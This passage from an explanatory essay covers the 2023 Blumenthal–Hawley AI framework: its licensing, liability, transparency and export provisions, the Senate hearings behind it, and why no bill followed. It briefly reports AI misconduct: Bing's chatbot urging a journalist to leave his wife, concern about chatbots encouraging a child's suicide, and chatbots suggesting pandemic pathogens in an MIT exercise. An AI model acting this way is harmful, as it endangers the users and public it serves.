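# The Blumenthal–Hawley Bipartisan Framework for a U.S. AI Act and Why It Stalled

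## What the framework said and where it came from

The Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act is an outline, about 500 words long, for a federal law on artificial intelligence. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley announced it on 8 September 2023, but it never became a bill. Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, chaired the Senate Judiciary Subcommittee on Privacy, Technology, and the Law. Hawley, a Missouri Republican, was its ranking member, the senior member from the minority party. The senators asked Congress to license the developers of advanced AI models, create an independent body to oversee them, let injured people sue, restrict exports of AI technology to hostile countries, and give consumers more information and protection.

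Senator Blumenthal's office published the text, which is about a page long. The copy in AGORA, a public archive of AI laws and proposals, is dated 7 September (*Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act*, 2023). The senators described their plan to the New York Times that day, and Kang (2023) reported in *2 Senators Propose Bipartisan Framework for A.I. Laws* that they intended to introduce bills based on it.

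### Two hearings and the memory of social media

The subcommittee held its first AI hearing on 16 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. Blumenthal opened by playing a statement written by ChatGPT and read in an imitation of his voice by a voice-cloning program trained on his Senate speeches. The transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I.* (2024), records different advice from three witnesses. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, suggested licensing and testing requirements for models above some level of capability. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, wanted a safety review before wide release, like the Food and Drug Administration's review of medicines, and an agency able to recall products afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM argued for regulating particular uses of AI instead of the technology itself, and did not think a new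 agency was needed.

Both senators initially had doubts about creating a new regulator. Hawley said that agencies usually end up under the control of the industries they oversee, and asked instead, "Why don't we just let people sue you?" Blumenthal, who had spent most of his career in law enforcement, warned that companies would outmaneuver an agency that lacked money and scientific staff. By the summer, both were more open to the idea. In June Hawley circulated five principles, which Axios' *Scoop* (2023) described: a right to sue over harm from AI models, stiff fines for collecting sensitive personal data without consent, limits on offering AI to children, a ban on importing Chinese AI technology or helping China develop it, and licences for making generative AI models (those that produce text, images or other content).

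At the next hearing, on 25 July, Blumenthal said he had come to think "some kind of regulatory agency" was necessary, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's record, *Oversight of A.I.* (2024). *The Future is Here* (2023), a client note by the law firm Crowell & Moring, counts the hearing as the full Judiciary Committee's fifth on AI that year. Seven AI companies had just made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, which Blumenthal called a start, but unspecific and unenforceable. He then listed the standards on which he saw agreement forming: licences for high-risk AI development, testing and audits, legal limits on uses connected with elections and nuclear warfare, watermarks and labels, and access to data for researchers. Most of these went into the September outline, but the limits on uses connected with nuclear warfare did not.

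The July witnesses were Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, and two computer scientists, Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Their testimony was more alarming than the testimony in May. Amodei said that AI systems might supply the missing steps for large-scale biological attacks within two or three years. According to Digital Watch's transcript, *US Senate Hearing on Oversight of AI* (2023), Bengio asked for licences and liability rules, and Russell asked for mandatory recalls of systems that broke the rules.

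Both senators kept returning to social media, mainly to argue that Congress had waited too long to regulate it. In their account, Congress had shielded a young industry from lawsuits, the companies had grown enormous, and by the time the harm to children was plain, lawmakers could not agree on rules. Blumenthal said in May that Congress had "failed to seize that moment". Hawley blamed the leadership of both parties for talking about Big Tech but never bringing meaningful legislation to a vote. In July he pointed out that Google, Microsoft and Meta were now prominent in AI as well.

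Altman thought the comparison with social media could mislead. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that one person uses a chatbot to make content, which then spreads by other means, so the remedy has to differ. The comparison was also awkward for anyone hoping to pass a law. Axios observed that earlier attempts to regulate social media through private lawsuits, consent rules for personal data and age limits had all failed under heavy lobbying. Hawley's June principles contained all three measures, and the framework included private lawsuits and milder versions of the consent rules and age limits.

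### An outline, not a bill

At a third hearing, on 12 September, Blumenthal described the framework as a blueprint and invited criticism "from any quarter", saying that he and Hawley had "no pride of authorship" (Senate Judiciary Committee, *Oversight of A.I.* transcript, 2025). He hoped for legislation by the end of the year. Inside Privacy (2023), a law firm's blog, also reported that he hoped to have a detailed proposal ready by then.

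The framework was an outline of aims, which no court or agency could enforce. To turn it into a bill, drafters would have to define every term, set out duties and penalties, and name an enforcer. Once a senator introduces a bill, it goes to the committee responsible for the subject. The committee may then hold a markup, a meeting at which members amend the text and vote on sending it to the full chamber, but many bills never get one. A simple majority can pass a bill on the Senate floor, but ending debate normally takes 60 of the 100 votes, so most contested bills need 60 supporters. The Senate can also pass a bill by unanimous consent, without a roll-call vote, if no senator objects. The House of Representatives must pass the same text, and the president must sign it, unless two thirds of each chamber vote to override a veto.

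Committee jurisdiction was also open to dispute. Hawley told Axios in June that any AI bill would have to go through the Judiciary Committee and his subcommittee. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Republican on that subcommittee, had said in May that the Judiciary and Commerce committees would need to decide together how to proceed on online privacy.

### Licensing and liability

The first of the framework's five parts is licensing. Companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose" models, such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and it would cooperate with other enforcers and report on AI's economic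 effects, including effects on employment. Its staff would be subject to strict conflict-of-interest rules. How such a licence might work was a main topic on 12 September.

The senators wanted both the oversight body and injured people to be able to act against companies whose systems breach privacy, violate civil rights or "otherwise cause cognizable harms", meaning harms a court will recognise. Injured people would have a private right of action, which lets them sue under a law without waiting for a government agency to bring the case. Without this right, a statute's enforcement depends on how many cases officials have the staff and the will to bring.

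When Hawley proposed this in May, Altman was puzzled and asked, "Can't people sue us?" In many cases they could. Montgomery pointed out that a company that discriminates in hiring or lending is responsible even if an AI tool made the decision. Hawley answered that no federal law guaranteed people harmed by generative AI a way into court, and he wanted a broad right to sue that would include class actions. Marcus objected that litigation can take a decade or more and that existing law has gaps, for instance over misinformation produced in bulk, where no single false statement is the problem. Hawley replied that the threat of a suit is itself powerful. Both points hold up. A large enough threat can change a company's conduct before any verdict, but only if the law clearly defines a breach, and the framework's phrase "cognizable harms" leaves that definition to someone else.

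The senators also asked Congress to clarify that Section 230 does not apply to AI. Section 230 is a 1996 provision that shields online services from most liability for what other people post. Senator Lindsey Graham explained the provision to the Senate Judiciary Committee by comparing an online service to a billboard. He said that someone who puts up a slander can be sued, but that Congress decided the billboard's owner cannot. To illustrate what he saw as the harm, he described a mother who reports the bullying of her child to an app three times, gets no response, loses the child to suicide and has no case against the company.

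The legal question is whether a chatbot passes on other people's words or produces its own. Marcus distinguished between reproducing content and generating it. On that view, Section 230 should not shield a company whose model writes a defamatory sentence. Altman did not claim the protection for OpenAI and doubted that Section 230 was the right legal framework, while Marcus cautioned that nobody knew for certain whether it applied. Because the law was unsettled, "clarifying" was a careful choice of word. Removing immunity would only take away a company's defence, and an injured person would still need a law that gives them a claim, which is why the private right of action matters too. Blumenthal and Hawley had already introduced a separate bill on Section 230 and AI that summer.

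Finally, the liability part names some harms for Congress to prohibit directly: sexually explicit deepfakes of real people made without their consent, child sexual abuse material produced with generative AI, and election interference. The senators wanted enforcers and victims to be able to take legal action against "perpetrators" as well as companies, so a person who used a model to make such images could be sued. On 12 September, Hawley joined Senator Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and two colleagues in introducing a bill against deceptive AI-generated content in elections.

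### Exports, transparency and consumers

The framework has one sentence on national security, a recommendation that Congress use export controls, sanctions and other legal restrictions to limit the transfer of advanced AI models, hardware and related technology to China, Russia and other adversaries, and to countries engaged in gross human rights violations. The list of countries is longer than in Hawley's June principles, but the framework omits the earlier ban on importing Chinese AI technology.

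Amodei had given the subcommittee a reason to put export limits in the same law as safety rules. He argues in Digital Watch's transcript that securing the supply chain, from chip-making equipment to the models stored on company servers, would let the United States impose strict standards at home without losing its lead. William Dally, chief scientist of the chip maker Nvidia, disputed the premise on 12 September, telling the Senate Judiciary Committee that no country or company controls a chokepoint and that software can go anywhere in the world at the press of a button. Nvidia had an obvious interest in that answer because it sells the hardware. But the point about software is a real difficulty for the framework, because it is much harder to control the transfer of a model than the shipment of a chip, and the senators did not mention models that developers publish for anyone to download.

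The transparency part has more detail than the others. Developers would have to disclose essential information about a model's training data, limitations, accuracy and safety, in simple language, to users and to companies that build the model into their own products. Independent researchers would get the data they need to evaluate a model's performance. Users would have a right to be told they are dealing with an AI system. Providers would have to watermark AI-generated deepfakes or mark them by other technical means. The oversight body would run a public database of models, including reports of serious incidents in which AI caused harm.

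Much of this came from the hearings. Blumenthal had proposed scorecards and "nutrition labels" for AI in May, and Altman liked the idea. Marcus supported it too, arguing that if outsiders do not know what a model was trained on, they cannot tell whether it has solved a test problem or memorised the answer. In July, Russell put the right to know whether one is talking to a machine first on his list.

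Watermarks had the weakest support in the evidence. Amodei favoured them, with a legal duty to label. But Bengio warned, according to Digital Watch, that people can cheaply adapt openly released models and will not all obey such a rule, and Russell added that short passages of text are very hard to identify as machine-made. In September, Dally and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, described a complementary method that the framework does not mention, in which a camera or recorder signs genuine material so that viewers can verify it. Woodrow Hartzog, a law professor at Boston University, objected more broadly to relying on disclosure. He told the Senate Judiciary Committee that transparency is a "half measure" that produces no accountability on its own, and he wanted outright bans on practices such as emotion recognition and predictive policing. The framework has no such bans, though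 its liability section addresses some of his complaint.

To protect consumers, the senators asked for "safety brakes" wherever companies use AI in high-risk or consequential situations. Their examples were notice that AI is making a decision, particularly an adverse one, and a right to human review. At the September hearing, Smith used the same phrase for an emergency stop for AI that controls a power grid or water supply, comparable to a circuit breaker in a house. A drafter would have had to choose one meaning or write two provisions. The same part of the framework would also give people control over how AI systems use their personal data, though without the fines in Hawley's June version.

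On children, the framework calls only for "strict limits" on generative AI. Hawley showed what he had in mind when he pressed Smith to raise the minimum age for Microsoft's Bing chatbot, then 13, and to verify users' ages. He cited a conversation in which the chatbot had urged a New York Times journalist to leave his wife. Smith would not commit to a higher age. He said Microsoft had fixed that fault by the next day, and he described a South Korean plan for AI tutors in mathematics, coding and English as a use that children should have. Hawley did not want children to be "your guinea pig" while the company learned from its failures. The framework's wording could mean either an age limit or a duty to design safer products, which would be very different laws.

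### What the senators left open

Smith praised the framework for not trying to answer every question, "by design", but the questions it left open were large. Senator Jon Ossoff, a Georgia Democrat, had told the witnesses in May that any AI law would need a section defining what it covers. The framework gives examples instead of definitions, and does not specify when a general-purpose model becomes "sophisticated" or which situations count as high-risk. It also does not divide responsibility between the company that trains a model, the company that builds a product on it and the person who uses it, a problem Altman had raised.

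The framework set no fines, criminal sentences or other penalties, and no budget for the oversight body, despite Blumenthal's own warning about agencies without resources. It also did not specify where in the government the body would sit. The body could have been a new commission, or an office in an existing department with some protection from political control. Blumenthal told the Senate Judiciary Committee in July that the body's title mattered less than its enforcement power and resources, but the framework did not settle those either.

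The senators also did not say whether the federal law would preempt, or override, state laws on the same subject. They suggested that Congress consider letting state attorneys general, a post both men had once held, enforce the new federal rules, but did not address whether states could keep or pass stricter rules of their own. In May, Marcus had said that if Missouri and California had different rules, a developer might have to train another expensive model for each.

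## How licensing would have worked, and the case for and against it

In the text that Senator Blumenthal's office published, the senators described their licensing scheme in five sentences. The heading calls for a "Licensing Regime", but the first sentence would only require companies "to register with an independent oversight body". Registering usually means giving a regulator information, while a licence requires permission that the regulator can refuse. The drafters' choice between the two would have made the law very different for a company with a model like GPT-4, OpenAI's most capable at the time.

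### One model through the scheme

The company would first need to know whether the scheme applied to it. It could be sure, because GPT-4 is the senators' example of a "sophisticated general-purpose" model, but a company with a slightly weaker model would have had to guess. Other definitions in use that month would have excluded GPT-4 itself. *Developing and Deploying AI Responsibly* (Smith, 2023), written testimony for Microsoft, described the White House's voluntary commitments as aimed at models more capable than released systems such as GPT-4. *Testimony of Bill Dally, Chief Scientist and Head of Research, NVIDIA* (Dally, 2023) did not count ChatGPT or Meta's Llama as frontier models either, since millions of people had already explored what they could do.

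At the Senate Judiciary Committee hearing on 12 September 2023, Senator Jon Ossoff asked whether a law should cover the most powerful models of the moment or every model above a set level of capability. Smith replied that people in industry, government and universities were still working on that. He gave the example of GPT-4, supposing it could do 10,000 things well. Such a model is expensive to create, he said, so there might be only one, two or ten of them, and a regulator could keep track. But an academic might build a cheaper open-source model that did only four things well, and someone might be able to use it to create the next pandemic virus. A threshold based on dangerous capabilities would cover that model, which one based on size or cost would miss, but only after somebody had tested for those capabilities.

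A company that had to register would file "information about AI models". The senators did not specify what information to file, when to file it, or which parts the oversight body would keep confidential and which it would put in its public database. Smith suggested that companies might give notice before large training runs, the long computations in which a model learns from data. At the hearing he added that they might also report when a run ended, so that an oversight body could follow the work as it might follow the building of a new airliner.

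The framework's wording leaves it unclear whether a company could then release its model without a licence. It does not explicitly forbid this, so on a mild reading the company could go ahead after filing its information, provided it kept up the required safety programmes. But the heading, and a later reference to "companies seeking licenses", suggest that the oversight body would have to approve first. Smith took the stricter view, and Blumenthal did not correct him. "You can't drive a car until you get a license," Smith said, and a company could not make its model available "until you pass through that gate".

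It was also unclear whether the licence would belong to the company or the model. A driver's licence belongs to a person, who can drive many cars. Later in the hearing, Smith compared AI models to planes instead. Boeing cannot sell a new plane to United Airlines until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified that plane as safe, and he imagined the same rule for a future "GPT-12". The senators wrote of auditing companies and setting conditions for developers, which sounds more like the driver's licence. If so, a licensed company could release its next model without new approval.

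Ossoff asked whether companies would need the licence to train a model, sell access to it, or use it in a product. Smith answered that it should mostly be a licence to deploy. The developer of a GPT model would need one before offering it to Microsoft, but Microsoft would not need another to put the model into Office. The framework, however, applies to companies "developing" models, and Hawley's June principles would have required a licence to make them. A licence needed only for release would come too late if a model is dangerous before then, for example because a thief could copy it or because the company uses it internally.

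To qualify, the company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before release, data governance and reporting harmful incidents. Smith thought a voluntary guide from the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the federal standards agency, could be useful for risk management. He wanted experts from inside and outside the company to take part in testing, which would include a search for dangerous or "breakthrough" capabilities. The senators did not say who would run the tests, or whether "data governance" meant protecting personal data, checking the quality of training data or respecting copyright. Incident reporting depends on an agreed definition of harm. In its comments on the framework, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University said the government would need to define safety, responsibility and harm before it could license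 anyone properly. CSET offered its work on the AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI, as a starting point.

All four conditions concern the company's procedures, not the model. A developer could test its model thoroughly, find that it gives real help to people making weapons, and still meet the testing condition as written. A bill would have needed another rule specifying which test results would prevent a release.

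The oversight body could then audit the company. Read literally, its power to audit "companies seeking licenses" would cover applicants but not companies that already had a licence, though the senators probably did not intend this. They gave no grounds for refusing a licence, no deadline for a decision and no right of appeal. They did not mention revocation either, although Senator Lindsey Graham had spoken in May of "an agency that issues a license and can take it away" (quoted in *The AI Regulatory Alignment Problem*, Stanford Institute for Human-Centered AI, 2023).

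The senators raised, but did not commit to, the option of letting state attorneys general enforce the rules too. This would have kept some enforcement going if the federal body lacked the money or will to act. But states could also have sued a company over tests the federal body had accepted, unless Congress decided whose judgement came first.

The senators meant the conflict-of-interest rules for the body's staff to slow the "revolving door" between regulator and industry. That would have addressed part of Hawley's complaint in May about new agencies. But the rules would also have made hiring harder, because many of the people best able to judge advanced models work for the companies that build them.

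### What the three witnesses wanted

None of the witnesses on 12 September opposed licensing outright, but they wanted different things from it. Smith called a licence "indispensable in certain high-risk scenarios" but not sufficient for every problem. In his written testimony he argued that most AI models, such as those that translate text or recognise patterns in images, need no new legislation. He wanted licences for a small class of highly capable models, because their makers cannot always predict what the models will do. Smith wrote that Microsoft tested its models, but that the risks were too important to leave to self-regulation.

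Smith also proposed licensing the data centres that run these models, which the framework does not do. Operators would have to meet standards for cybersecurity and physical security, know who their customers were, and be able to shut down an AI system that controlled critical infrastructure. Developers of highly capable models would have to use licensed data centres. This would give the government a second place to intervene if a developer's own safeguards failed. It would also suit Microsoft, which runs data centres and would gain customers if other companies had to use licensed ones.

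Dally focused on how AI is used. Society already licenses people and firms in driving, flying, medicine and banking, and Dally wrote that AI services in high-risk sectors "should be subject to licensing requirements as well". When he spoke to the senators, he changed "should" to "could" and added "when necessary". He told Ossoff that a model choosing a medical procedure needs stricter rules than one controlling a building's temperature. He thought startups working on general models needed no special regime.

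He also rejected one of the main reasons for licensing frontier models, the fear that they might escape human control. Uncontrollable artificial general intelligence, he told the Senate Judiciary Committee, "is science fiction, not reality". He argued that AI is a program that takes an input and produces an output, so it can cause harm only through what people connect to that output. For critical uses, he said, people can put a human between the output and what it controls. Blumenthal replied that "science fiction has a way of coming true".

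Dally's argument shows that people can keep control, but not that they will, since a company may save money by removing the human. It is also hard to reconcile with another part of his written testimony, where he says that an AI can do only what its makers train it to do, but also that frontier models may have "unexpected, difficult-to-detect new capabilities". If the second statement is right, a company can connect a model to something important without knowing everything the model can do. Smith gave much the same reason for wanting a licence.

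Hartzog worried that a licence would achieve too little. In *Prepared Testimony and Statement for the Record* (2023), he described audits, assessments and certifications as necessary "half-measures" that companies turn into box-ticking. These measures risk making lawmakers and the public think the problem is solved while leaving the companies' financial incentives unchanged. He wanted Congress to add duties of loyalty, care and confidentiality towards the people whose data and decisions AI systems handle, and he wanted courts to treat a harmful AI design like a defective product.

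Hartzog's criticism applies closely to the four licence conditions, since a company could satisfy all of them on paper. The senators gave facial recognition as an example of a high-risk use, but Hartzog wanted to ban biometric surveillance, which identifies people by their faces or bodies, in public spaces. He did not think better testing would solve the problem, arguing that more accurate systems are, if anything, more dangerous because they are more useful to anyone who wants to dominate or manipulate people. If he is right, a licence for accurate facial recognition would give official approval to a more dangerous system. At the hearing, he did credit the framework with bringing "lots of different tools" to the problem, and its right to sue would provide some of the liability he wanted.

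In the second round of questions, Hawley asked why parents should trust Microsoft with their children, and Smith answered, "That's why you have a licensing obligation." Hawley replied that no such obligation existed yet and that he wanted a commitment from the company now. He did not ask how a licence would be designed in his written follow-up questions either. Smith (2023) answered questions on China, access to data and the minimum age for the Bing chatbot, and Dally (2023), in *Questions for the Record*, answered three on chip supplies and American leadership in AI.

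### The objections and the replies

Critics doubted that anyone had a defensible test for deciding when to refuse a licence. Guha, Lawrence and colleagues (2024), in *AI Regulation Has Its Own Alignment Problem*, use biological weapons as an example. In a 2023 exercise at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, students without scientific training tried to get chatbots to help them cause a pandemic. Within an hour, the chatbots had suggested four possible pathogens and explained how to make them from synthetic DNA. But Guha and colleagues found substantially similar pointers by browsing Wikipedia. To justify refusing a licence, a regulator would have to measure how much help a model adds to what people can already find, which the exercise did not do. Guha and colleagues compared Wikipedia with the ChatGPT of the time, so their finding is weak evidence about later models, but regulators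 would face the same measurement problem with those.

The government would also need people able to run such tests. *Position* (2024), a paper on technical research and AI governance, warns that gaps in tools and talent could make regulation both weak and counterproductive. Stanford HAI estimated that it would take "months, if not years" to set up an agency, rules on who needs a licence and testing standards.

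Smith thought AI could follow the example of aviation, which has combined industry standards, national regulation and international coordination since the 1940s. He said that good practice for training and testing AI models was already emerging. Blumenthal cited the Boeing 737 MAX, which Boeing had to redesign after it crashed, and said other countries had looked to the United States for the redesign and approval. The example supports licensing less well than he suggested, because the plane had passed certification before it crashed. Aviation regulators also know clearly what failure they want to prevent, while a general-purpose model can fail in many different ways depending on how people use it.

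The critics' alternative was closer to the framework than their tone implies. Stanford HAI recommended incident reports and third-party audits under government supervision, so that officials could learn about the risks without a huge increase in staff. The senators had also included incident reports, along with audits by the oversight body itself. Much of the dispute is therefore about which measures should come first. Congress could begin with registration, reports and audits, and add the power to refuse licenses once the regulator knew what to test for. That sequence is sensible if dangerous models are still some years away, but if they arrive sooner, companies will still be the ones deciding whether to release them.

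Licences can also protect market leaders, because large firms can afford lawyers, testers and delays more easily than small ones. Stanford HAI warned that licensing could concentrate power in "a handful of well-resourced companies" and impede useful safety research. *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* (2024), a personal essay, calls prior approval "massively onerous" and argues that rules should favour newcomers, partly because spreading power over AI among more companies seems safer. Microsoft and OpenAI, which could both afford a licence, supported licensing.

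Smith accepted that a licence should not be so hard to get that "only a small number of big companies" could have one, and that developers should not need one if their work did not call for it. A high threshold makes that achievable, because a company that can pay to train one of the ten most capable models in the world can also pay to test it. But the framework would also require licences for high-risk uses, so a small firm selling a modest facial recognition system would need one too. The objection that licensing shuts out small companies is much stronger in that case, and the senators proposed no exemption or simpler procedure for them.

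The framework did not address the problem of models that anyone can download, even though the senators had written to Meta in June 2023 about the leak of one of its models. Dally told the Senate Judiciary Committee that even very large models would fit on a large USB drive, and that people who could not create them in the United States would create them elsewhere. He concluded that the government could regulate how people used models but would struggle to regulate their creation. When Ossoff asked how anyone could police a small, dangerous model on an offline device, Hartzog answered that perfect control would require unprecedented surveillance and was impossible anyway.

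Smith proposed building safeguards into data centres so that open models could run there without causing harm. This would help only when people used those data centres. Once a developer has published a model, it cannot recall the copies, and it may never hear about many of the incidents it is supposed to report. Revoking its licence would not stop anyone using the model. A check before release therefore matters more for open models than for models that stay on a company's servers, and simple registration matters less. But a strict check could stop publication, and *Preliminary Thoughts on AI Safety Regulation* credits the open-source community with most recent progress in AI safety. Smith asked Congress to consider the effect on open-source models carefully, but did not say what the rule should be.

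Finally, some people doubted that a new body was needed, since existing agencies already regulate most of the things AI is used for. Mintz's *Leader Schumer Holds Senate's Inaugural AI Insight Forum* (2023), a law firm's summary, reports that Lina Khan, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, thought existing agencies were competent to regulate AI. Stanford HAI warned that a "super-regulator" could duplicate or contradict their work. Smith wanted a new agency but agreed that it could not do everything. He said nobody would want to move the approval of every new drug from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to an AI regulator, so the FDA would have to learn to assess AI itself.

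Blumenthal answered doubters by pointing out that the country has specific rules for car safety and medical devices even though it also has general laws against unfair business practices. Existing agencies do leave a gap for general-purpose models, since the FDA can judge a medical product built on GPT-4 but has no reason to examine GPT-4 as a whole. That argues for a body that licenses the most capable models and leaves their uses to the existing agencies. The senators' proposed body would have covered high-risk uses as well, so both it and the FDA could have reviewed a hospital's diagnostic system. The framework's only guidance on which of them would decide was an instruction to "cooperate with other enforcers."

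### Federal policy after 2023

Altman had already asked for a licensing agency in May 2023, so with Smith's support in September, two of the leading AI companies had publicly backed licensing.

Federal policy later moved away from that idea. According to a Hoover Institution paper on AI regulation, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary arrangement for leading AI companies to share models with federal evaluators. The order expressly bars reading it as authority for mandatory licensing or "preclearance" (approval before release). President Trump had withdrawn a more ambitious draft because he did not want to hinder American leadership in AI.

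## Why no bill followed in 2023 and 2024

Blumenthal and Hawley did not introduce a bill based on the framework in 2023 or 2024, and no draft of one became public. Opponents could have kept a licensing bill from passing, but senators do not need permission from a committee or party leader to introduce one. Why the two senators never did so is therefore a separate question from whether a bill could have passed.

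The end-of-year target for legislation seems to have been Blumenthal's own. When he mentioned it to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 September 2023, he corrected "we hope" to "I hope, at least". He also planned more hearings, because he thought the way to build a coalition was to inform his colleagues.

The subcommittee continued to hold hearings on AI. The one on 17 September 2024 was its sixth in the Congress that began in January 2023, according to Senator Blumenthal's office (*Blumenthal & Hawley to Hold Hearing on Artificial Intelligence Regulation*). The witnesses included Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, and former researchers from OpenAI and Google (Hendrix 2024, *Transcript*). Blumenthal had warned a year earlier about letting "this horse get out of the barn". The witnesses thought Congress could still act in time, according to an attendee's account from Princeton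 CITP, *How to Conduct AI Oversight*. The framework was still the 2023 outline when AGORA collected its copy the day after the hearing.

### Hawley's attempt to pass one part

On 14 June 2023, before they published the framework, the two senators introduced one piece of their plan as a bill, the No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act. According to Tech Policy Press's bill tracker, it would have removed Section 230 protection from an online service if the conduct behind a claim involved "the use or provision" of generative AI. The bill did not provide for licences, an oversight body or safety tests.

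Even so, the bill drew opposition from left and right. The law firm Akin Gump's note *Industry and Civil Society Groups Unite Against Bill Undermining Section 230* (2023) describes a letter to Senate leaders organised by TechFreedom, a think tank that favours light regulation. The American Civil Liberties Union and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which defend free speech, signed it, as did the industry group Chamber of Progress and the conservative group Americans for Prosperity. They wrote that the bill would threaten free expression, content moderation and innovation.

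One problem was the breadth of the word "use". *The Day Ted Cruz Stopped A Bad Internet Bill*, a hostile account on the technology blog Techdirt, objected that a service using AI would have less protection than its competitors, even over other people's speech. On that reading, a website that used AI to summarise customer reviews might have to defend a lawsuit over a customer's accusation.

On 13 December 2023 Hawley asked the Senate to take the bill away from the Commerce Committee and pass it immediately by unanimous consent. His speech is in the Congressional Record under *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2024* (2023). He said that 58 per cent of children had used generative AI in the past year, and that almost 30 per cent had used it for anxiety or mental health problems. If a chatbot encouraged a child to commit suicide, he argued, the parents should be able to sue,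 as they could sue a company that put asbestos in baby powder. He also stressed how little the bill did, saying that it "doesn't contain regulation."

Ted Cruz of Texas, the senior Republican on the Commerce Committee, objected, which stopped the bill. He first complained that the committee had held no hearing or markup on it. He contrasted the bill with an earlier law that narrowed Section 230 to fight sex trafficking, which had 70 Senate cosponsors, a long debate in committee and only two votes against it.

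Cruz also disagreed with the bill itself. He told the Senate that American AI startups had attracted more than $38 billion in investment that year, over 14 times as much as Chinese companies, and that he wanted the United States to keep that lead. He thought it dangerous for the government to play "a very heavy hand" in regulating AI. Hawley reminded him that he had once favoured letting people sue technology companies instead of micromanaging them, and asked why AI should be different. Cruz replied that he still supported liability if it was "focused" and "targeted", but not "simply unleashing trial lawyers" on every company working on AI.

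That is the clearest evidence of opposition to any part of the framework. Cruz would presumably have objected more strongly to the full framework, because it called for a regulator as well as lawsuits. He also sat on the Judiciary Committee, so he would have had a say in a licensing bill whichever of the two committees took it up.

But one objection does not show how a vote would have gone. Techdirt reported a rumour that no Democrat was interested in opposing Hawley's request. If it was true, the bill may have had a good deal of support. Senate leaders would have had to give the bill floor time to test that, and its supporters would probably have needed 60 votes.

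### Unready senators and a separate effort by their leader

John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican on the subcommittee, told the Senate Judiciary Committee on 12 September that most senators knew little more about AI than that it might make life much better "if it doesn't make our lives worse first". He said they were "not nearly ready" to write a bill that looked "like somebody designed it on purpose", and he expected "baby steps". His own proposal, with the Democrat Brian Schatz, would have required the owner of an AI system to tell consumers that its content was machine-made and who owned the system.

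Kennedy praised Blumenthal and Hawley for knowing a lot about the subject and was not attacking their framework, but they would have needed Republicans like him. Democrats and their allies held 51 seats, so even without defections they needed at least nine Republicans to reach 60 votes. Some Democrats also had doubts. Mazie Hirono of Hawaii asked what avoiding "half measures" could mean for a technology that anyone can use for anything, and worried about unintended consequences.

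Blumenthal's plan for more hearings suggests that he partly agreed with Kennedy about what senators knew, and it is also a plausible reason for not introducing a bill. The framework left its most difficult terms undefined, and a bill would have forced the sponsors to define them before they had a coalition. Neither man gave this reason, so it remains an inference.

Meanwhile, Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, was running a separate effort. In June 2023 Axios reported that he had formed a working group on AI legislation with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Mike Rounds and Todd Young. Neither Blumenthal nor Hawley belonged to it. Between September and December, the group held nine private AI Insight Forums, where senators heard from company executives, researchers and campaigners.

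The first forum took place on 13 September, the day after the hearing on the framework. Hawley thanked Brad Smith of Microsoft for answering questions in public and said "that's the way that this ought to be done". Blumenthal more diplomatically welcomed the forum, thanked Schumer for his support and called the two efforts complementary, but hoped that some of the forum's invitees would testify before his subcommittee.

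Schumer's group published its policy roadmap in May 2024. The group recommended at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI outside defence, and asked committees to consider a long list of subjects. It did not recommend licensing AI developers. The closest it came was asking for a way to decide when the government should require testing before a model's release. National Journal's *Senators release bipartisan AI regulatory framework, but legislation remains far away* reported that the group had left most of the bill-writing to the committees.

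The forums took up time in the months when Blumenthal had hoped to produce legislation. As majority leader, Schumer also largely controlled which bills reached the Senate floor, so his choice of a slower process mattered. There is no public evidence, though, that he asked Blumenthal to wait. The roadmap could not have caused the missed deadline, because it came out more than four months later.

### Which committee would decide

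Schumer's group also returned the work to the committees without settling which one was in charge. Blumenthal and Hawley had written their framework in a Judiciary subcommittee, while the Commerce Committee handles communications law, consumer protection and most technology bills. According to Miller (2023), in *Transcript*, the September hearing was one of two Senate subcommittee hearings on AI that day. A Commerce subcommittee held the other.

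The two senators ran into this with their Section 230 bill. Although both sat on Judiciary, the Senate sent the bill to Commerce the day they introduced it, as ProPublica's *S.1993* records. Section 230 is part of the Communications Act, which falls under Commerce. The bill then went six months without a markup. Cruz, the committee's senior minority member, used that against Hawley in December, but its Democratic chair, Maria Cantwell, set the agenda.

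A bill with all five parts of the framework would have raised the same problem on a larger scale. Judiciary had a good claim to the provisions on rights to sue, Commerce had a good claim to the consumer rules and perhaps the oversight body, and export controls normally belong to the Banking Committee. The sponsors could have split the plan into several bills, but that would have separated licensing from the parts that had more support. They could also have drafted it so that most of it went to Judiciary, but that would have invited a dispute with Commerce. These are reasons to expect delay, but there is no record of a committee claiming or refusing the framework.

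### Lighter bills also stalled

If licensing was what doomed the framework, bills without it should have done better. Four of them make a useful comparison.

| Bill | Main effect | Progress in committee | Result on the Senate floor by the end of 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No Section 230 Immunity for AI Act | Remove a legal defence for services using or providing generative AI | No markup before Hawley's request | Cruz objected to unanimous consent, December 2023 |
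| STOP CSAM Act | Reduce technology companies' immunity over child sexual abuse material | Judiciary approved it | A Democrat objected to unanimous consent, February 2024 |
| Protect Elections from Deceptive AI Act | Ban deceptive AI-generated content about federal candidates | Rules approved it, May 2024 | No roll-call vote |
| Thune–Klobuchar bill | Require reports on important AI systems and self-certification of the riskiest | Commerce approved it, July 2024 | No roll-call vote |

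John Thune, then the second-ranking Senate Republican, and Amy Klobuchar introduced the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act in November 2023. It would have required companies using AI for important decisions, such as those on jobs, housing or credit, to report to the Commerce Department on how they designed and tested their systems. For the riskiest uses, including some in critical infrastructure, the department would have set testing standards and companies would have certified their own compliance, without having to wait for a regulator's permission.

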